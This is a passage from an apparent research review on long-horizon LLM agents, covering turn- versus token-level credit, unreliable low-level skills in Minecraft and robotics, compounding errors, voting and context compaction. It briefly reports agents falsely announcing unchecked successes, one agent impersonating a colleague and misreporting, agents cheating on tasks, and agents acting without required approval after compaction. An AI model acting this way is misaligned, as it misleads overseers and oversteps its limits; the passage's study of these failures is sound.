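The Multiscale method had the highest score on all nine of its measures, at both model sizes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it answered 48.1% of BrowseComp-Plus questions on the first attempt, against 43.8% for the best baseline. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, it scored 39.5% against 35.6%, and on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, 9.9% against 9.3%. With a larger model the gains were 3.6, 3.8 and 0.1 points. These are not results for turn-level credit alone, however, because the method adds differences between tokens to the credit for each turn:

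$$A_{t,i} = A_t + \beta\,\big(a_{t,i} - \bar a_t\big).$$

Here a_{t,i} is a separate estimate of credit for token i, and ā_t is its average over the turn. The credits assigned to the tokens vary around the turn's credit, which is their average. With β = 0, every token in the turn gets the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues arrived at the same formula with a different critic, which has one output for turns and another for tokens. The two papers include several comparisons of token-level credit, turn-level credit and the combination. The figures below are success rates in percent.

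| Test and model size (billions of parameters) | Token credit | Turn credit | Turn credit plus token differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| GAIA, 4 | 31.7 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| HLE, 4 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), reward only at the end, 3 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| ScienceWorld, 7 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5, critic trained on both units | 67.4 | 59.8 | 72.8 |
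| WebShop, 1.5, critic trained on one unit | 44.8 | 68.0 | not applicable |

The first three rows compare standard PPO with the Multiscale method at β = 0. Turn credit scored higher each time, but by at most 2.5 points, and each setting had only one training run. SAO, a stronger token-level method in the same study, outperformed turn-only credit on all three tests, scoring 43.8%, 35.6% and 8.2%. Adding the differences between tokens raised scores by 6.3, 5.3 and 2.0 points, more than switching from token credit to turn credit did.

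Turn credit more than doubled token credit's success rate on Sokoban and did clearly better on ScienceWorld. The WebShop results are a reason to be careful about generalizing, because the better method depended on how the team trained the critic, which has little to do with where the agent makes its decisions. Token credit did better by 7.6 points when the critic learned to predict values for both units, but turn credit did better by 23.2 points when the critic learned only the unit in use. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested most of their trained models three times with different random draws, but they didn't repeat the training, so the results don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

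The evidence that whole turns help control the size of updates is cleaner. The Multiscale team kept the credit the same and replaced the probability ratio of the whole turn with a separate ratio for each token. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's three scores by 2.4, 3.1 and 1.0 points.

A turn may also be too short to contain a whole decision. An agent that compares several products before buying one, for example, may need four turns for a single decision. *Beyond Timestamps* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) groups turns into spans of varying length, using the same semi-Markov model that covers options. Its method compares the agent's reasoning at each turn with its reasoning in other attempts at the same task, and starts a new span when the set of similar turns in those attempts changes sharply. Spans averaged 4.4 turns on ALFWorld, 3.9 on WebShop and 2.2 on a set of search questions.

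On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 78.9% of tasks when credit was assigned by span, compared with 77.3% by turn, 71.1% by token and 69.5% by random spans. These rates are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would mean the model solved two more tasks with spans than with turns, and eight more with turns than with tokens. The results therefore favor turns over tokens, but they don't establish that spans are better than turns.

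Turns are therefore a good unit for passing credit across a long run, and sometimes a much better one than tokens. This does not show that each turn is a single decision. If it were, dividing a turn's credit among its tokens should help little, but on the search tests it helped more than switching to turns did. However, token differences could also help just by correcting a poor critic, and none of these experiments rules that out.

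## When low-level skills do not carry out the instruction

Turn-level credit treats each turn as one long action. An instruction such as "mine iron" is one action only if something else does the mining, which in most robots and many game agents is a learned controller. The planner needs the controller to work from the current situation, even if the character is in a forest with no ore in sight, and to finish with iron in the inventory. The planner also needs an accurate report of whether that happened.

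When a low-level skill fails to carry out an instruction, the planner must deal with details that the instruction was meant to hide, such as where the ore is or whether the character is stuck in a pond. This is called *abstraction leakage*. An unreliable skill doesn't always cause it. Sutton and colleagues' planning methods can handle an option that fails three times in four, as long as the planner's model of the option includes those failures, but an instruction such as "mine iron" doesn't specify a failure rate.

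### Starting in the wrong place

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, measured how much a skill's success depends on where the agent starts. Their Minecraft agent, Plan4MC, learned to mine, to fight and to place blocks by trial and error, without recordings of human play. In an early test of five skills, success rates after training ranged from 0% to 40%. When the team placed the target closer to the agent at the start, the rates ranged from 14% to 99%.

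The main difficulty was finding things. On open plains, an agent acting at random gets only about 5 blocks from its starting point in 500 steps, and the nearest tree is usually more than 20 blocks away. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a separate skill that explores until it detects the target and then walks to within three blocks of it.

In the final tests, six manipulation skills succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time when the finding skill ran first, and between 2% and 7% of the time without it. A seventh skill, placing objects, did not depend on it. The planner's instruction "get milk" would be the same in both cases. To make it work, the plan needed an extra step, "find a cow".

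### Ending somewhere else

A controller can also start in a suitable place and then do something other than what the planner asked. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a robot system in which a vision-language model (a model that reads both images and text) sends waypoints to a second network that produces the movements. The second network also receives the camera image and the original instruction, and it relies on these so heavily that the waypoints have almost no influence on the final action.

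The planner in such a system makes very few consequential choices, because different waypoints would have led to nearly the same movement. A low count of consequential choices can mean that the planner's prior has settled the details, which is good, but it can also mean that the planner has no control over what happens.

### Reporting the wrong result

A false report of success can come from the program or from a separate model that monitors the robot. In the dragon run, for example, an agent announced a success that its script had never checked. A false report does more damage than an ordinary failure because the planner moves on to the next step as if the last one had worked.

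An accurate report can also mislead if it contains too little information. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes XENON, an agent that learns the game's recipes from experience. After each instruction, its planner receives only "success" or "failure". A failure could mean that the planner chose the wrong action, that an ingredient was missing, or that the controller failed to carry out the instruction.

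XENON keeps count of successes S and failures F for each pair of item and action, and discards the action once

$$F \ge S + 2.$$

Suppose "mine" is the right action but the controller succeeds at it only one time in four. The first two attempts both fail 56% of the time, and XENON then discards the correct action. Once XENON has discarded all three available actions (mine, craft and smelt), it treats the recipe as wrong and changes it, so failed mining attempts can leave the agent with a false recipe.

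Lee and colleagues ran this planner with three controllers and counted how many of 67 items it learned the correct requirements for. It learned about 60% with STEVE-1, a learned controller that uses the keyboard and mouse. It learned about 90% with hand-written code for Mineflayer, the library used in the dragon run, and 97% in a text version of the game, where every valid instruction succeeds.

The gap was widest for six items made with redstone, a mineral used in machines. XENON learned none of them with STEVE-1, five with Mineflayer and all six in the text version. After several failed revisions of an item's recipe, XENON gathers eight units of every material it has used so far and tries again. This strategy could not work with STEVE-1, which never collected more than seven units of gold in one game.

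### Right plans and failed tasks

Researchers have to score the plan and the result separately to see how much of a failure is due to the controller. An early example is SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model chose among a robot's trained skills in a real kitchen. Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots* defines the two measures the team used. The *plan success rate* is how often the robot chose the right skills for an instruction, and the *execution success rate* is how often it carried out the instruction successfully.

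According to the project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the robot planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. If every successful run also had a correct plan, the robot carried out 88% of its correct plans. The planning and execution rates were 14 and 13 points higher than in the first release, so the earlier rates were 70% and 61%. The same calculation for that release gives 87%. The skills therefore seem to have been about as reliable as before, with almost all of the improvement coming from better planning.

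Later robots still fail more often in execution than in planning. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), a vision-language model chose skills for a humanoid robot and monitored their progress. The robot completed the whole sequence in 73% of 40 trials. Failures most often occurred because a skill did not work, usually during grasping, when the object was in a position that the training data had not covered. Monitoring errors were the second most common cause, with the model sometimes marking a step as finished too early. Planning errors were the least common. The ranking is less certain than the overall success rate because it divides only about 11 failed trials among three causes.

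*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, includes an offline test of planners. Using 562 labelled frames from 145 scenes, vision-language models had to break a task into steps, judge whether a step was complete, keep track of where things were, and decide when to move on. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 80.8%, but only 70.8% on keeping track of where things were. In live runs with learned controllers, the main bottleneck was the controllers' failure to handle the objects named in the instruction. They spent most of their allotted time moving aimlessly while trying to reach those objects.

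The 80.8% probably overstates how well such planners do in live runs, because planners working from a still frame do not have to recover from the controller's mistakes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which vision-language planners performed substantially worse when something went wrong during execution. A bad controller can therefore lower a planner's score, so the two scores are not fully independent.

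The same split appears in robots that have no separate planner. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared networks that turn images directly into arm movements. It counted misunderstandings of the task separately from execution failures, such as an unstable grip or a movement repeated without progress. Execution failures remained high for every model, including π0.5, which misunderstood the task least often.

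### Crafting as a built-in command

Minecraft researchers often avoid the problem by scripting the hardest parts of control. *BAR* (2025) presents a planner that works backwards from the goal, so that "obtain a diamond pickaxe" leads to "craft the pickaxe" and then to the materials it needs. *BAR* reports that current controllers cannot reliably do the mouse work that crafting requires, so it uses fixed scripts for crafting, smelting and equipping tools, and a learned controller only for mining and digging.

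In XENON's MineRL experiments, crafting and smelting succeed automatically if the agent has the ingredients and has chosen the right action. These commands work wherever the agent is standing, produce the named item, and fail only when the plan is wrong.

Both teams also made the rest of the game easier. The BAR team placed ore around the agent's starting position, removed the monsters and kept the world bright. Lee and colleagues used a procedure from an earlier agent that has a 10% chance at each time step of placing ore near the agent, at most once per level of depth. They then repeated some tests in the ordinary game with three planners that all knew the correct recipes. The figures below are success rates, in percent, for goals grouped by the material they require.

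| Planner | Iron, extra ore | Iron, ordinary game | Diamond, extra ore | Diamond, ordinary game | Gold, extra ore | Gold, ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus-1, an earlier agent | 23 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| XENON | 83 | 24 | 75 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| A planner that is always right | not tested | 27 | not tested | 0 | not tested | 0 |

With a perfect plan, STEVE-1 succeeded on 27% of the iron goals and on none of the diamond or gold goals, because it could not gather the rare ores. Baker and colleagues' VPT agent, which had no planner, found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games. The tests differ, but a good plan can't make up for a controller that rarely finds the ore.

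The scores with extra ore are still useful evidence about planning. XENON and Optimus-1 used the same 7-billion-parameter language model and the same controller, so the 60-point gap on iron reflects how they planned. Optimus-1 chose an invalid action in 37% of its failed games and left out a necessary step in 44%, compared with 2% and 0% for XENON. But XENON's 75% success rate on diamond goals applies only when ore is easy to find, and its score in the ordinary game was zero.

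BAR's main scores measure performance in the game even less directly. They compare each written plan with one that three experienced players agreed on, and a step counts as correct only if it is in the same position in both. After learning from earlier runs, BAR matched 86% of steps on tasks that involve gold. This understates the quality of the plans, because one missing step puts every later step out of position. On average, each plan needed fewer than one correction.

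BAR also tested its plans in its simplified world, and better plans did help there. An agent that normally plans as it goes succeeded more often when given BAR's plans. BAR stores pieces of a plan for reuse if the plan succeeded in at least three of ten runs, treating a high success rate as a sign of a good plan. With an unreliable controller, a good plan could fall below that threshold.

### Reactions and clicks

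BAR's peaceful, well-lit world also removes most situations that require a quick reaction. A two-second call to a language model lasts 40 game ticks. In the dragon run, each agent called its model about once every 16 seconds on average. If a monster attacked between calls, only the program already running could respond.

Fast tasks therefore limit how much a planner can do through instructions alone, because the controller has to react, as it did on Jiang and colleagues' table. Builders of robots usually add another layer. The humanoid had a planner, learned skills and, below them, a whole-body controller trained by reinforcement learning. The task still required decisions about balance, and the controller had to learn how to make them in advance, during training.

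Agents that use desktop software seldom need to react quickly, but many still have to click and type. An agent that tells a mouse where to click has to do both the planning and the low-level control. Suppose a "Save" button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A random click would hit it about once in 864 attempts. A model that can see the button does far better, but it still has to write the coordinates, and writing 741 instead of 841 puts the click outside the button.

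The details of the text therefore matter more in a click than in most of the invoice repair. All three assumptions can fail here too. A pop-up may cover the button, the click may land on "Save as", and a click on an empty part of the screen produces no error message, whereas a command that names a missing file usually does. Some interfaces give the agent a numbered list of buttons and text fields, so it can choose "item 14" instead of a point on the screen. This reduces the choice to a few dozen items if the software labels its parts correctly.

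### Scoring skills by feasibility

SayCan's remedy was to estimate in advance whether each skill would work. The system had 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For an instruction i and a situation s, it chose the skill π with the highest value of

$$p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

The right-hand factor is the language model's probability that the description ℓ is a sensible next step. The left-hand factor is the probability c that the robot will complete the skill from its current state. Ahn and colleagues obtained c from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting the expected return is the probability of success.

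Suppose no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The project's website shows a similar real case. Ahn and colleagues report that adding the feasibility scores nearly doubled performance compared with systems without them.

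The method adds no new decisions for the planner, but it must score all 551 skills at every step, and it limits the robot to that fixed list. The scores can also be wrong. Ahn and colleagues found that skills copied from human demonstrations worked better than those trained with reinforcement learning, yet the estimates of success still came from reinforcement learning. The system could therefore estimate one policy's chance of success and then run a different policy. After each skill, it added the skill's description to the language model's prompt whether or not the skill had worked, so only the feasibility score could show a failure.

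A more recent version, *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), looks further ahead by building a tree of possible subgoals. It estimates each subgoal's probability of success using recordings of both failures and successes. With three levels and three candidates at each branch, it makes 39 estimates before the robot moves. This brings back much of the search that high-level actions were meant to avoid, though the planner searches by computation rather than by moving the robot.

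### Feedback and replanning

If a skill fails, the planner can try again or choose something else. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this helps with Plan4MC's learned skills. ChatGPT first listed what each skill requires and produces, and a search program used the list to build a plan that was correct if the list was. One version planned once and stopped at the first failed skill. Another planned again after every skill. A third used ChatGPT as the planner instead of the search program and told it what had failed. Each figure is the average success rate, in percent, over ten tasks with 30 games per task.

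| Planner, with the same skills | Wood | Stone | Iron | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, planning once | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Search, planning after every skill | 41.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 |
| ChatGPT, planning after every skill | 26.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 24.7 |

Replanning raised the success rate on stone and iron from zero to more than a quarter of games. It also needs time for retries, and halving the length of the games cut the search planner's success rate on iron from 26.7% to 14.3%.

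Retries add decisions. If attempts are independent, a skill that works 16% of the time needs about six attempts on average, and one that works 71% of the time needs 1.4. A list of ten instructions can easily become thirty or forty. Most of these repeat an earlier choice. The search program repeated choices without error, but ChatGPT had to reread the situation each time and made more mistakes on the long tasks. The skills were the same in the last two rows, so the planner can matter a great deal even when the controller is poor.

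Feedback helps most when it gives a reason. Lee and colleagues found that when the only feedback was "success" or "failure", asking a language model to correct its own knowledge of recipes worked no better than leaving it uncorrected. Both versions levelled off at about 40% of the items, while XENON's counting rule reached 60% or more.

*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a two-armed robot system that plans with formal symbols and then computes the movements. That computation can fail if the arms would collide. More rounds of correcting the plan consistently raised the system's success rate. It beat a vision-language model that planned directly, by 17.5% on average. The direct planner often produced plans that ran successfully but pursued the wrong goal, an error the controller would not report.

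### Checking the result

A planner can check the outcome itself instead of relying on the controller's report. Suppose a skill works 70% of the time, and a checker judges success and failure correctly 90% of the time. Without the check, 30% of attempts leave an unnoticed failure. With it, only 3% do, but another 7% succeed and are needlessly repeated. The check adds one judgment per instruction. This calculation assumes that the checker is equally accurate in easy and hard cases, but the humanoid's checker made mistakes in hard cases, where an object was almost in the right place.

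If XENON has not obtained an item after a set interval, the language model describes the current image in words and decides whether the controller needs a temporary instruction, such as "get out of the water". This raised success by 5 points on diamond goals, 6 on gold and 7 on armor, but by only 1 on iron. It also means the language model has to handle details of movement that an instruction like "mine iron" was supposed to leave to the controller.

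### Letting the planner write its own skills

In software, and in games with a programming interface, the planner can also repair or replace a skill, as the agents in the dragon run did with the library's faulty crafting function. Writing a skill involves many small choices that are already made in a ready-made skill, such as how long to wait and when to give up. But the agent can reuse the result. If a function takes five turns to write and debug and the agent calls it 100 times, that work adds a twentieth of a turn to each call.

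Faldor and colleagues didn't run the same agents without this ability, so how much it helped is unknown. The benefit also depends on what the program can sense. A robot reaching for a cup has only its cameras and other sensors, not the exact positions that Mineflayer supplies, so it may need a learned controller to grasp the cup.

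## How errors add up over thousands of turns

An agent whose skills all work can still fail because the run is long. The invoice repair takes 30 turns, but *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averages 154 turns per problem on a set of software bugs. Each agent in the dragon run called its model about 6,000 times. Even if only a few of those turns involve a real decision, a long run is almost as easy as a short one only if the other turns almost never go wrong, or if the agent can repair the damage when they do.

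### When every turn has to go right

Suppose each of n turns goes right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong turn ruins the run. The chance of success is

$$P = p^n.$$

At p = 0.99, the agent finishes a 30-turn run 74% of the time and a 154-turn run 21% of the time. It finishes a 3,000-turn run about once in 12 trillion attempts. Turning the formula around gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

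$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with p = 0.99 has an even chance of finishing 69 turns, and an agent with p = 0.999 has an even chance of finishing 693. For an even chance at 3,000 turns, p has to be about 0.99977, or one error in 4,300 turns. (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to hours of human work instead of turns.)

Suppose the invoice agent gets each of its three consequential choices right 90% of the time and each routine turn right 99.9% of the time. It succeeds in 71% of 30-turn runs, and nearly all the failures come from the three choices. With the same three choices in a 3,000-turn run, it succeeds only 3.6% of the time, and the routine turns cause most of the failures. A routine turn has only one sensible answer, but the agent can still mistype a file name or misread a number, so a long run can fail through slips alone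 even if it contains few decisions.

### Errors that the agent can repair

The formula is too pessimistic for most real work, because people and agents can often undo a mistake. Let e = 1 − p be the chance of an error at each turn, and suppose the agent notices and repairs each error with probability r. If only unrepaired errors ruin the run, the chance of success is

$$P = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

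The table uses e = 0.01.

| Share of errors repaired | 30 turns | 300 turns | 3,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 86% | 22% | 0.00003% |
| 90% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Compared with an agent that repairs none of its errors, one that repairs half can work only twice as long at the same success rate, while one that repairs 99% can work 100 times as long. If each repair takes ten turns, the 3,000-turn job grows to about 3,330 turns, and the 74% success rate in the last row falls to 72%.

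Repair also reduces the number of consequential choices, because a wrong choice doesn't change the outcome if the agent notices and undoes it in time. The number therefore depends on how quickly the environment reveals mistakes, as well as on the task. About 600 programs failed in the dragon run. If every unrepaired error had been fatal, the agents would have needed to repair about 99.9% of the errors for an even chance of finishing. But these errors came with messages, which makes them the easiest kind to notice.

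Agents do much worse with errors that give no obvious sign. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median first fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures can't serve as an estimate of r, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent repaired an error and went on to succeed.

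A few actions may decide the outcome of a long run. In one reported run, an agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the run's 98 actions decided the outcome. The agent could have corrected the mistake on any later turn, but it never did.

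How an agent chooses its steps also affects whether it recovers from errors. In the predictable environments of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of steps recovered consistently, wherever the first error occurred.

### Following a given plan for longer

Both formulas treat the error rate as constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The instructions specify every step, so the task gets longer only by adding turns.

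All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B was the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, yet its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. One error therefore makes the next more likely, and a long run does worse than the constant-error formula predicts. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

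Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, while even the largest models without reasoning could not reliably add more than six. GPT-5's result corresponds to a constant accuracy of 99.99% per step, but a model can in principle add numbers in parallel, so GPT-5 may not have taken 2,176 sequential steps.

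Results from 2026 mostly confirm that small errors accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for solving a puzzle and asked for longer and longer lists of moves. Their accuracy fell as it would if random errors were accumulating, which is evidence against the idea that their reasoning breaks down at some length. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models in 10,664 runs and found that a curve of the form pⁿ fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

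Mittal's absolute figures are less useful because the tasks were artificial and the models were mostly small or old. He also projects a 24% success rate at 100 steps from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but compounding 0.61 over 100 steps gives about 10⁻²¹. The 24% is probably an average over models and tasks, some of which were nearly perfect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that real results fall both above and below the constant-error model's predictions.

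In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory lapses became the main causes of failure. The number of turns was a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. A robot agent could fail completely on a task of three consecutive movements, while web agents handled the same number of steps.

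### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) worked directly on lowering the error rate in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that try to write out a whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

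The team's system makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new arrangement. For each move, the system keeps drawing answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

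$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the whole run succeeds with that probability raised to the power of 1,048,575. Suppose the model makes one error in a thousand moves, roughly the rate they measured for short answers. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

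The system also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. It made every move correctly when it used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and required a lead of three votes to accept an answer.

Longer actions would have made this much more expensive. If one call produced a block of m moves, the votes would have to agree on the whole block, and the cost would rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, the task would cost 2.7 times as much with blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 times as much with blocks of 1,000. Long actions can make a task easier to learn, but they also make its errors more expensive to correct.

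Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that it helped only slightly on their running totals. This was probably because every sample continued from the same faulty history, and because the right answer was rare when a turn involved two additions. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.24 to 0.85 between different open models. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would leave 21% to 90% of its error, however many models vote.

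Meyerson and colleagues found less correlation between errors. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. Their result also depends on using a puzzle with a known strategy and answers that a program can compare exactly. They say they tested execution and leave the discovery of strategies to future work. If an agent had to work out the strategy first and most of its samples favored the wrong one, voting would select it.

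### What the agent forgets

Each call in the Hanoi run needs only the current arrangement, but most agents also need their history. Over thousands of turns, that history outgrows the *context window*, the amount of text a model can read at once. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarizes its work, the software deletes the history, and the agent continues from the summary. In the invoice repair, the summary might mention the edit to the date reader but leave out why the agent ruled out the display code. The agent could then investigate the display code again.

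In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced agents to compact their context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on tasks that included rebuilding a program and reproducing a research paper. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. The team attributes the stable scores to the agents' progress being in files, which they could read again after each compaction.

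The team came closest to measuring the loss of reasons when it deleted the agents' earlier reasoning before each summary. GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models did as well as before. The evidence is weak because the test covered only three papers with two runs of each, but it suggests that some agents rely on reasons that aren't in their files.

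Rules are more vulnerable because they often exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task had three, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. If every summary had lost the remaining rules at the first one's rate, 2.9 would have been gone by the tenth, so the loss was slower than simple compounding. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The cheating that the team saw began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain how it started.

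In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested how such omissions affect agents' behavior. In one of its examples, an agent has to restore a failed service but must wait for the release owner's approval. The summary keeps the goal but omits the approval, so after compaction the agent makes a consequential choice, whether to wait, without the information it needs. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary kept such constraints, but did so in up to 87% of cases when it left them out.

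A shorter history can also help. When Sinha and colleagues removed older turns, their models lasted longer because they needed only the latest total and no longer saw the old errors. Mittal found the opposite on tasks where agents lost a record of their own earlier reasoning. The effect depends on whether the deleted text contained anything the agent can't recover.

### Which long tasks keep few consequential choices

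Suppose an agent has to fix 100 separate bugs like the one in the billing program, a job of 3,000 turns and 300 choices in total. If it gets each choice right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 300 right is about one in five million. But if a test after each attempt shows whether the repair worked, and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each bug, it fixes all 100 about 75% of the time. Few of the 300 choices are then consequential, because a wrong one usually just leads to another attempt.

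Suppose the first repair involves redesigning the database, and the other 99 build on it. The tests for the first repair pass, and the flaw in the design appears only at the sixtieth repair. The agent would have to redo dozens of repairs, so the early choice matters no matter how good the later tests are. Retrying also can't recall an email or undo a payment. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the other 60, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

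Even a long run has few consequential choices when a reliable check follows each small piece of work, mistakes are easy to undo, and the files or the screen show everything the agent needs. Much routine programming meets these conditions, and so does a Minecraft game in which the character can respawn after dying. In open-ended research, the number of consequential choices is likely to grow with the length of the run, because each finding changes what to do next and a mistake may go unnoticed for days. The number is also likely to grow in work that depends on instructions the agent received only once.

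## Does human working time measure how many choices a task needs?

Formulas for how errors add up require a count of turns or choices, which is unknown for most tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If tasks that take people longer also contain more consequential choices, the horizon would be a rough measure of how many such choices an agent can get through.

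### How METR computes the horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Its tasks include writing functions, training classifiers and solving security puzzles, and a program scores each attempt. The current version has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and typically about four engineers make a timed attempt at each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish the invoice repair in 20, 30 and 45 minutes and a fourth fails, the human time is 30 minutes, and the failed attempt isn't counted.

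Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve to its results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, and α and β are fitted separately for each model. The chance is 50% where the right side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

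METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) again got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 89 days for models released since 2024.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated.

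### What METR does not claim

In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours, and it is a poor guide to how many turns the model took.

The number is also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) warns that the result depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid human times and used an expert's figure instead. Few of the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, have measured times.

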